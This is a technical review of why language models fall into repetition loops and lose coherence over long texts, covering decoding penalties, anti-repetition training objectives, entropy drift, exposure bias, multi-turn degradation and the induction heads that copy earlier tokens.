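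Training data also can't explain every difference between models. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. In 43% of Pythia-160m runs, the model ended up repeating one token forever, compared with 5% of GPT-Neo-125m runs. Larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline token in more than half of their runs, more often than three of the four Pythia models, but almost never stayed on it. These results don't measure self-reinforcement, because a two-token window is too short to hold a repeated sentence, and a comparison of finished models can't overturn an experiment that changed the training. They do suggest that a network's design or training details affect whether it stays on a token after reaching it.

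## 2019 to 2024: penalties and training objectives against repetition

Each repetition makes the next one more probable, so a loop is easiest to stop early. Researchers have tried to do this by lowering the scores of repeated tokens during generation and by training the model to give those tokens lower probabilities. Much of this work started with news summarization, where sampling is a poor remedy. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) compared decoding methods for BertSum, a summarization model, on New York Times articles. BertSum's ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one, fell from 48.73 with beam search to 42.33 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and a second score that gives credit for similar meaning also fell.

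### Coverage and three-word blocking

A summarization model can repeat itself because its attention returns to a part of the article that it has already summarized. *Get To The Point* (2017), by Abigail See and colleagues, proposed keeping a record of where the attention has been. At each step, the model spreads attention weights that add up to one over the words of the article. The coverage vector c adds up the weights from all earlier steps. The model receives this vector as an extra input, and training adds a loss for returning to words it has already covered:

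coverage loss at step t = Σᵢ min(aₜ(i), cₜ(i))

Here aₜ(i) is the attention on word i at step t, and cₜ(i) is the total attention that word received in earlier steps. Suppose an article has three words and the first step gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss at the second step is 1 if it uses the same weights and 0.4 if it uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

See and colleagues added coverage to a model that had already trained for three days, then trained it for two more hours. ROUGE-1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53, and duplicate phrases became about as rare as in human summaries. The coverage loss was essential, because the extra input alone did not noticeably reduce repetition. The model still scored slightly below a program that copied the first three sentences of each article, which scored 40.34. Coverage also needs a source text, so it can't help a model that is continuing a story.

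Blocking repeated word sequences during generation is simpler and needs no training. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human summaries in two news collections almost never contained the same three-word sequence twice. During beam search, they therefore gave zero probability to any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. For example, after "The ferry was late. The ferry", the rule forbids "was". This stops the sentence from repeating, but also rules out new sentences such as "The ferry was full".

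Lin and colleagues measured the effect on a model that writes a paragraph about an image. A softer version of the rule, which allowed some repeats, cut the share of duplicate three-word sequences from 0.530 to 0.094, compared with 0.042 in human captions. The share of repeated single words fell only from 0.723 to 0.575, still above the human 0.421.

The rule suits short news summaries better than other texts. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) discusses a variant for programs that build summaries from whole source sentences. This variant skips any sentence that shares a three-word sequence with one already chosen. It helps on news but may lower scores on scientific papers, probably because a paper must repeat terms such as "magnetic resonance imaging".

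### Lowering the scores of used tokens

A softer approach lowers a token's logit without ruling the token out. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wanted a decoding method that was reliable on facts but did not loop. Asked for the capital of Australia, their example of a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but sampling will sometimes pick Melbourne. Greedy decoding gets the answer right but repeats itself in longer texts. Their repetition penalty divides the logit xᵢ of every token that the model has already generated by a constant θ:

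x′ᵢ = xᵢ / θ

They recommended greedy decoding with θ of about 1.2, and noted that this works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

OpenAI's programming interface offers two penalties that subtract from the logit instead. If token i has occurred nᵢ times, its new logit is:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − f nᵢ − s [nᵢ > 0]

The frequency penalty f applies once for each occurrence of a token. The presence penalty s applies only once, because the square bracket is 1 if the token has occurred and 0 otherwise.

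The DRY penalty ("don't repeat yourself"), which a developer known as p-e-w published in 2024, targets sequences instead of single tokens. For each candidate token, it looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurred earlier, followed by that candidate. If the run has m tokens and m is at least an allowed length a, the new logit is:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − c b^(m − a)

Common settings are c = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2.

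Suppose a model has written "The ferry was late. The ferry was", and the only possible next words are "late" with logit 3, "full" with logit 2 and "ferry" with logit −1. The last three tokens, "The ferry was", also appeared earlier, where "late" followed them. DRY therefore subtracts 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 from the logit of "late", which lowers it to 1.6, below the logit of "full".

| Penalty | New logits (late, full, ferry) | P(late) | P(full) | P(ferry) |
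|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, −1 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Repetition, θ = 1.2 | 2.5, 2, −0.83 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.022 |
| Frequency, f = 0.5 | 2.5, 2, −2 | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 |
| Presence, s = 0.5 | 2.5, 2, −1.5 | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.011 |
| DRY | 1.6, 2, −1 | 0.390 | 0.581 | 0.029 |

Under greedy decoding, only DRY breaks the loop at this point.

The repetition penalty is flawed because it raises negative logits. Dividing the logit of "ferry" by 1.2 changes it from −1 to −0.83, an increase, even though the word has already occurred. The problem can affect the most likely word too. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −1, −2 and −5 would give the three words the same original probabilities as 3, 2 and −1. But the repetition penalty would then raise the probability of "late" from 0.721 to 0.742.

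Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library avoids this by multiplying negative logits by θ instead of dividing them. The size of the effect still depends on where zero falls relative to the logits. With this correction, the probability of "late" drops to 0.613 for the first set of logits and to 0.686 for the second. The frequency, presence and DRY penalties don't have this problem because they subtract from the logits.

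If the model writes another copy of the sentence anyway, the repetition and presence penalties on "late" stay the same. The frequency penalty doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the DRY penalty rises from 1.4 to about 23 because the matching run is now eight tokens long. A growing penalty matters because self-reinforcement keeps raising the probability of a repeated phrase and can outgrow a fixed penalty. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) includes a sample of English text that repeats "of the state" over and over despite a repetition penalty of 1.2.

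### Repetition that a text needs

Stronger penalties can damage ordinary text, which depends on repetition. Xu and colleagues point out that a long article has to repeat set phrases and the names of people and cities. A program must use the same name for a variable each time, a list of data records repeats its field names in every entry, and each row of a table needs the same separators. Blocking repeated three-word sequences could make the second row of a table impossible to write correctly. Chen and Wang found the most loops in tables, logs and data records, so penalties do the most damage in the kinds of text where they seem most necessary.

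DRY limits this damage by stopping its search at certain tokens, by default line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, but the model may still misspell long names. If a full name takes six tokens, the last token of its second mention follows a matching run of at least five. The common settings subtract about 4.3 from that token's logit, which divides its odds against an unpenalized token by more than 70.

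Frequency penalties cause a different problem in long texts, because a token's count never goes down. With f = 0.3, the penalty subtracts 30 from the logit of a comma that has occurred 100 times, which divides the comma's odds relative to an unused token by about 10¹³. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding with a frequency penalty, the model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that.

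The repetition penalty worked better in their tests but still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. A penalty high enough to prevent these loops made it hard for the model to use spaces and full stops. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023) describes a Swedish model built on the design of CTRL. Without a penalty, this model often repeated phrases of up to five words, but larger penalties made the lengths of its texts more variable.

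Ginart and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, proposed a penalty based on the way compression programs find repeated strings. It adds to each token's logit a multiple α of the number of bits that the token would cost to store:

- A token that hasn't occurred in the last 512 tokens costs about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 128,000.
- A token that last occurred δ tokens ago costs log₂ δ bits, so at most 9.
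- A token that extends a matching run costs between −1 and 0 bits, because the program only has to make an existing copy instruction slightly longer.

Common tokens lose only a limited amount, however long the text becomes. With α = 0.15, the value used in the tests, the largest possible gap between two tokens is 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 logits, or a factor of about 15 in their odds. That is too little to end a loop in which each token already has a probability of 0.99, so the method presumably stops loops before they reach that stage.

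In tests of QwQ-32B and a smaller reasoning model on difficult science and mathematics questions, the LZ penalty removed nearly all loops, even under greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. It slowed generation by 0.55% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.03% for one with 32 billion. Ginart and colleagues expect it to do worse when the task requires repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

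### Unlikelihood training

Penalties leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, and Welleck and colleagues argued that those probabilities were the real problem. Their unlikelihood training adds a term to the usual loss for each token:

loss = −log p(target) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The target is the next token in the human text. The sum runs over every token c that has occurred in the context, except the target. Suppose the training text is "The ferry was late because the fog was thick". Before the last word, the model gives "thick" a probability of 0.2, "late" 0.6 and "dense" 0.2. The usual loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. With α = 1, "late" adds −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92, and this term grows without limit as the probability of "late" approaches one.

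Because the sum excludes the target, training never directly penalizes a correct repeat. But the loss still lowers the probability of every other word already used, whether or not repeating it would have started a loop. The loss is also applied only to human text, which contains few loops for the model to learn from.

The sequence form therefore uses the model's own output. The model takes 50 tokens of an article as a prompt and greedily generates the next 100. Every token xₜ in the continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram adds −log(1 − p(xₜ)) to the loss. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model for 1,500 updates, using this loss for about half of them and the model's original training loss for the rest.

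| Training | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Token form | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence form | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both forms | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | – |

The sequence form reduced repetition more than the token form did and did not raise perplexity. It also worked on an already trained GPT-2 model, where seq-rep-4 fell from 0.506 to 0.042.

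When both models used beam search, human judges preferred text from the model with both forms to text from the standard model 82% of the time. Its advantage over simpler remedies was less clear. Crowdworkers preferred it to the standard model with nucleus sampling 59% of the time and with four-word blocking 60% of the time, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers, who gave fewer ratings, preferred it 83% and 74% of the time, respectively.

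### ScaleGrad

Lin and colleagues proposed a different change to the loss, ScaleGrad, which pushes the model towards words it hasn't used yet. During training, it multiplies the probability of every unused token by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one:

p̃(i) = γ p(i) / Z if token i is unused, and p(i) / Z otherwise

Z is the sum used for the rescaling, and the loss is −log p̃(target). An unused target has a lower probability under p̃ than under the model's ordinary distribution, so training pushes its probability up harder. The model uses its ordinary probabilities to generate text.

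In the fog example with γ = 0.2, Z is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.68, and the adjusted probabilities are 0.06 for "thick", 0.88 for "late" and 0.06 for "dense". The table shows the direction and relative size of each method's push on the logits.

| Word | Probability | Standard | Unlikelihood, α = 1 | ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thick (target) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +1.10 | +0.94 |
| late (used) | 0.6 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −0.88 |
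| dense (unused) | 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

Lin and colleagues claimed that unlikelihood training can lower the probability of the correct word when a word already used has a probability above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 here. The fog example meets this condition, yet unlikelihood training pushes the correct word, "thick", up more than the other two methods do. Their argument assumes that training shrinks the gradient at every step, but training moves the logits in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlikelihood training does have a smaller flaw in this example, since it also pushes the incorrect word "dense" up slightly.

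ScaleGrad still did better in their experiments. They trained GPT-2 further on Wikitext-103 and also tested it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Their perplexities can't be compared with those of Welleck and colleagues, who divided the text into whole words.

| Training | Duplicate 3-grams, Wikitext-103 | Perplexity, Wikitext-103 | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
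| Standard | 0.424 | 13.24 | 33.95 |
| Unlikelihood, token form | 0.291 | 16.06 | 41.23 |
| ScaleGrad | 0.143 | 14.20 | 40.73 |
| Human text | 0.037 | – | – |

Two judges preferred ScaleGrad's continuations to those from unlikelihood training 70.5% of the time. Both methods widened the models' vocabulary but worsened their predictions of unfamiliar material, raising perplexity on newspaper text by about a fifth.

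For image captions, three-word blocking improved quality more than either training method, and it requires no change to training. The quality score, which measures overlap with human captions, was 10.51 with standard training, 14.65 with unlikelihood training and 19.42 with ScaleGrad. Adding blocking to standard training raised the score to 22.77. ScaleGrad with blocking scored 24.62, while unlikelihood training with blocking scored 22.25, slightly below standard training with blocking.

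### DITTO

Neither unlikelihood training nor ScaleGrad distinguishes between the second copy of a sentence and the tenth. Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to reverse self-reinforcement directly. They took a random sentence from the training data, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to make each copy less probable than the one before:

loss = −log(1 − |pₙ(l) − λ pₙ₋₁(l)|)

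As in the measurements of self-reinforcement, pₙ(l) is the probability of the l-th token in copy n. Training holds the earlier probability, pₙ₋₁(l), fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by changing the later one. The loss is zero when the later probability is λ times the earlier one. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next, then 0.1 and 0.05. With λ = 1, it would stay at 0.4 instead of rising.

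Half the updates used this loss and half used ordinary text, so the model could still learn that names and fixed phrases recur. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Wikitext-103 under greedy decoding:

| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token form | 28.30% | 7.40% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
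| Unlikelihood, both forms | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.00% | 5.24% | 25.84 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO was the only method that improved perplexity, whereas repetition dropout had raised it considerably. Unlikelihood training with both forms produced far less repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that its text was usually irrelevant to the opening it was continuing. This probably explains its low MAUVE score and why judges preferred DITTO over it 65% of the time.

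Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with each method. The probability of another copy still rose with every repeat after unlikelihood training or ScaleGrad, but dropped quickly after DITTO. This is good evidence that training can remove self-reinforcement for whole sentences. But 22% of the 4-grams in the DITTO model's output were still duplicates, 20 times the human rate, so much of the remaining repetition must take other forms.

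The advantage of all these methods also shrinks when the model samples. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, duplicate 4-grams made up 1.40% of the standard model's output and 0.98% of DITTO's, both close to the 1.10% in human text. MAUVE was 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for DITTO. Judges still preferred DITTO's text 65% of the time, so the training may improve quality in ways these scores don't measure.

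### Contrastive training and search

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* blamed degeneration on the way models represent tokens. A network turns each token in its context into a vector, a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The paper argued that these vectors crowd together, so that the network represents different tokens in almost the same way. Contrastive training spreads them out by adding a loss for each pair of different positions i and j in a text:

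loss for a pair = max(0, ρ − 1 + sim(hᵢ, hⱼ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two vectors and sim is their cosine similarity. With ρ = 0.5, training penalizes any similarity above 0.5.

Contrastive search then uses the vectors to choose each token. It takes the k most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

score(v) = (1 − α) p(v) − α max sim(h_v, hⱼ)

A candidate's maximum similarity is its similarity to the closest earlier token. Suppose α is 0.6, "late" has a probability of 0.6 and a maximum similarity of 0.95, and "full" has a probability of 0.3 and a maximum similarity of 0.4. "Late" scores 0.24 − 0.57 = −0.33 and "full" scores 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12, so the method chooses "full". If the vectors were crowded together, the maximum similarities might be 0.97 and 0.95. "Late" would then score −0.34 and "full" −0.45, so the method would choose "late" and the loop would continue.

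*Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su, 2022) later challenged this account, although Su had helped develop the original method. After checking more models, he found crowded vectors only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. Contrastive search therefore worked on other models without special training. In tests in 16 languages, it did better than earlier decoding methods, and in 12 of those languages judges rated its text about as highly as human text.

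Su's result makes the search method more useful but weakens the idea behind it, that crowding causes loops. GPT-2 Large was not crowded, yet most of its greedy texts ended in a loop in Holtzman and colleagues' tests. Crowding therefore can't be the general cause, though it may make loops worse in some models.

### Costs and current use

Penalties and blocking add almost no computation and leave the model's perplexity unchanged, since they don't alter the model. Contrastive search doesn't alter it either, but at each step the model has to process all k candidates to obtain their vectors. ScaleGrad takes about as much computation as ordinary training. DITTO took 10,000 extra updates in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Sequence-level unlikelihood training took only 1,500 updates, but for about half of them the model first had to generate a continuation one token at a time.

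Researchers still train models on their own loops. Cardoso and colleagues do this for document transcription, and Liquid AI has adapted the idea to reasoning models. These methods teach the model to prefer a better output, whereas unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the bad one.

Penalties remain available, but many systems leave them off. OpenAI fixed the frequency and presence penalties at zero for o1. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, supports the repetition, frequency, presence and DRY penalties but disables all four by default. Ginart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading chat models had largely stopped needing a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. They gave no measurements to support this, and they also reported loops from leading models in the code editor Cursor.

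Open reasoning models are the main exception. In its 2025 documentation for Qwen3, Alibaba suggested a presence penalty between 0 and 2 if the model repeated itself endlessly. It warned that higher values could sometimes cause language mixing and a slight drop in performance. Switching languages can avoid the penalty because a word and its translation are usually different tokens.

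## 2020 to 2026: how very long text drifts and loses coherence

A text can avoid repetition and still lose coherence as it gets longer. Each sentence may be new and grammatical while names change, the subject shifts and later passages contradict earlier ones. Neither penalties on repeated words nor sampling, the usual remedy for loops, prevents this.

### Entropy that rises with length

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how uncertain a model becomes as it continues its own text. They gave each model some human text, sampled more than 500 continuations from its full distribution, and calculated the entropy of the next word at each position. The exponential of this entropy is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. If a model matched human writing, this number would stay close to its perplexity on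 human text, however long the continuation. They took the value at the 700th word as the long-run figure.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy at word 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network, news | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Attention-based network, news | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

One continuation from the attention-based news model began with a company called Bluepoint Games, which became BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive, and finally BlueMountain.

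Braverman and colleagues also explain how a model with good perplexity can do this. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at each word, it has a 0.1% chance of switching permanently to random words. This raises its perplexity on human text by only about 0.1%, because human texts never switch. But 63% of the 1,000-word texts it generates will have switched by the end.

Their correction raises the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. They proved that the power that best predicts human text also brings the entropy into line, without worsening perplexity. But the rescaling needs a sum over every possible text, so they also tried a version that looks only one word ahead:

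p̃(w) = p(w) exp(−a H(w)) / Z

Here H(w) is the entropy of the following word if the model picks w, a is a number fitted to human text, and Z is the sum used for rescaling. Suppose two words each have probability 0.5, but H(w) is 2 for the first and 5 for the second. With a = 0.5, their probabilities become 0.82 and 0.18.

This lowered the long-run figure for the Penn Treebank model by almost 20. Samples from a corrected news model were also shorter and stayed on topic better. But Braverman and colleagues chose many of the openings because the original model had written unusually long continuations for them, which biases the comparison in favour of the correction.

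Larger models have barely reduced this drift in prose. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code, generating up to 1,024 tokens per text. Entropy rose as the generated texts got longer, while the models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The gap between entropy and loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have a gap about 11% smaller for prose and 50% smaller for code.

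Cao and colleagues suggest that a model derails when it generates something it saw only once in training. In a simplified version, the chance of this happening falls as m^(1/s − 1), where m is the amount of training data and s is the Zipf coefficient. For prose, s is close to 1, so more data hardly lowers the chance. For code, s is about 1.5, so the chance falls as m^(−1/3). The measured rates roughly fit these predictions, but three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

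Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy, which helps explain how chat models write long, coherent answers. Both also made the models worse at predicting human text, which Cao and colleagues count as a loss of diversity. They proved that a correction without this loss is possible in theory, but their procedure requires too much computation to use.

### Do errors compound?

A common argument is that long text must fail because errors compound. If each token has an independent error probability e, a text of n tokens contains no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and about 0.00005 for 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this form of the argument to a 2023 post by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun.

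The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance that a text has no errors. It predicts incoherence only if one error spoils everything after it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument and explicitly makes a similar assumption, that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an error.

The result is different if a text can recover after going off track. Suppose it goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.01 at each token. As the text gets longer, the share of time it spends off track levels off at about 9% (0.001 / 0.011).

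Giving up independence doesn't by itself make the outlook better, because one error can also make others more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple formula for the failure probability at step t:

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q is the initial failure probability and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.005, the failure probability reaches 0.012 by step 500. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case in which the divergence between a model and its teacher grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length can quadruple the divergence.

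Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, matter for coherence. If k of the n tokens are key, they estimate the chance of a correct text as:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and assume that errors on the others become negligible. But if these key tokens stay at 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length, and the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially. With an error rate of 1% per key token, that chance is 0.40 for 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 for 10,000. Their argument works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they assume but haven't measured.

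They also note that a majority vote over several sampled solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. This suggests that different attempts fail in different ways, but not that a model recovers from its errors within a single text.

### The evidence on exposure bias

Work on exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output, tests more directly whether errors accumulate. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), an earlier version of *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues had a model trained on Wikipedia continue both human passages and its own samples. If errors accumulated, the continuations of its own samples should have become worse, relative to those of human passages, as the samples got longer.

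For passages of 20 to 60 tokens, most automatic scores differed by less than 1% between continuations of human passages and continuations of the model's own text, and the gap did not clearly grow with passage length. Human raters scored the quality of the two kinds of continuation at 3.74 and 3.72 out of 5 for 20-token passages, and at 3.61 and 3.59 for 60-token passages. Shuffling the words of the human passages had a larger effect, lowering BLEU by about 6% at 20 tokens and 9% at 60, but this effect faded as the model kept writing.

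Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found the opposite: errors do accumulate and harm the text, and perplexity doesn't capture this. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of their measure, which adds up how far a model diverges from a reference model along the text it generates, then subtracts the total expected without exposure bias. For example, if the expected divergence is 0.1 per token, the expected total for 100 tokens is 10, so a measured total of 14 is an excess of 4, or 40%.

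Differences in passage length may explain part of the disagreement. Braverman and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found entropy rising over hundreds of tokens, while He and colleagues tested passages of at most about 100 tokens. The effect could be negligible at 60 tokens and still be large at 700.

### Loops, drift and noise at different temperatures

Text can drift away from its opening even at temperatures between the low ones that favour loops and the high ones that produce noise. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) gives an example using a prompt designed to cause drift, "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the". A model wrote "ground" and then began describing Batman as a fictional superhero.

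Physicists call an abrupt change between such regimes a phase transition, but studies place the boundaries at different temperatures. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found "frozen" output below a temperature of about 0.02 and random output above about 0.5. It describes the upper boundary as a gradual crossover, partly because a program that ignored context and drew words by their overall frequency also had such a boundary. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found a transition near a temperature of 1. Output had repetitive structure below the transition and most closely matched human text around it.

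Correlations between words fade slowly with distance, following a power law, and this is part of the evidence for a transition. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports such correlations in an artificial language with no apparent critical temperature, so these correlations alone are weak evidence. No single temperature separates drift from noise in every model.

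Topic drift is also hard to measure because word choice changes over the course of good writing too. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compared the words at the beginning and end of texts of 100 tokens or more, and every decoding method had a drift score above 0.88. But the normal ferry passage, which stays on one subject throughout, scores 0.82 if drift is one minus the share of distinct words that its two halves have in common.

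### When the opening leaves the window

Drift is harder to reverse once the opening has dropped out of a sliding context window, because the context then contains the original subject only if later text has restated it. If a story about a missing logbook describes a storm for a full window without mentioning the logbook, nothing in the context can lead the model back to it.

A related design, sliding-window attention, lets each position attend only to nearby ones. *RangeSWA* (2026) compares it with full attention in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. In the printed example, full attention produced a lot of repetition, while sliding-window attention drifted off topic. The paper's own method stayed on topic and reduced the repetition score from 4.95% to 0.73%, but this is only one example.

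Removing older text from a model's context can also help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 study of long tasks, models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Google's Gemma 3 12B performed better when its context included only the most recent turns. This worked because each step of the task needed only recent information, whereas writing a novel usually requires information from much earlier in the text.

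### Long stories and diaries

Long-form writing benchmarks test free-running text most directly, because the model writes thousands of words without new information from a user. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which counts contradictions in stories of about 8,000 to 10,000 words. Contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, with a correlation of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so length predicted contradictions much better for the first model than for the second.

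Proportional growth means that each additional page adds roughly as many contradictions as the one before, so errors don't accelerate as they would in the worst-case calculations. *ConWriter* (2026) likewise found that longer stories usually carry more risk, but that errors per 10,000 words don't always rise with length.

These results may not extend to whole novels. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) notes that a judge reading 50,000 or 100,000 words at once misses many contradictions, which makes long stories seem more consistent than they are. In that paper, the judge therefore looks for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking that passage against all the earlier text.

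Some models stop writing long before contradictions become the main problem. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ending a 40-day diary after three sections and 313 tokens. Raising the logits of section titles at regular intervals led the model to complete the diary in nearly 6,000 tokens. Another sample continued but became ungrammatical, with phrases such as "hope restoration progress evident visibly transformed landscapes".

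### Conversations and long documents

Two other kinds of test measure something different from this decline, though they are often cited as evidence of it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready.

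Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming and summarization. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

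They ran each task ten times, measuring ability by the 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Setting the temperature to zero nearly eliminated the variation in GPT-4o's answers to complete instructions, but still left a gap of about 30 points in these conversations.

Repeating the user's information helped on four of the tasks:

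| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces, over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with earlier ones repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. This resembles compounding error, because a mistake stays in the context and affects what follows. But it is almost the opposite of topic drift, since the model relies too heavily on its early text. The drop also appeared in conversations of only two turns, so great length can't be the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, and report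 that a method for closing this gap substantially reduced the drop.

Long-context tests give the model a lot of text to read but usually ask for a short answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models questions about collections of documents. With 200,000 tokens of context, GLM-4.6 had a fabrication rate of 78.6%, and 11.6% of its answers ran until they reached the token limit. The paper treats reaching the limit as a sign of lost coherence, although some of these answers may just be long. Answers rarely reached the limit when the question was about a single document, but did so more often when it required combining several.

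Hardware can produce similar failures. In the same tests, Meta's Llama 4 models almost never reached the limit when running properly. But on one type of AMD processor they generated an endless string of replacement characters, and on Intel's Gaudi 3 every answer lost coherence.

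## 2022 to 2026: the parts of the network that copy

Repetition can reinforce itself only if some part of the network detects that a phrase has occurred before and makes the token that followed it more likely. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions to a token's vector, and neurons then respond to patterns in the resulting vector and add more information.

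Researchers look for the parts of the network that cause loops in two ways. They record which attention heads and neurons are active during a loop, but this evidence is only correlational, because a neuron may respond to a loop without helping to cause it. They also switch neurons off or on and see whether the text changes, which gives causal evidence.

### The induction head

An induction head continues a sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe how this works in a two-layer transformer given the sequence A B C … A:

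1. A head in the first layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for B now shows that it followed A, and the vector for C that it followed B.
2. At the final A, an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches, so most of the head's attention goes to B.
3. The head copies B into the vector at the final A, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

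In "The ferry was late. The ferry", the word "was" followed "ferry" the first time, so the head copies "was". Once the model has written "was", the same steps make "late" more likely.

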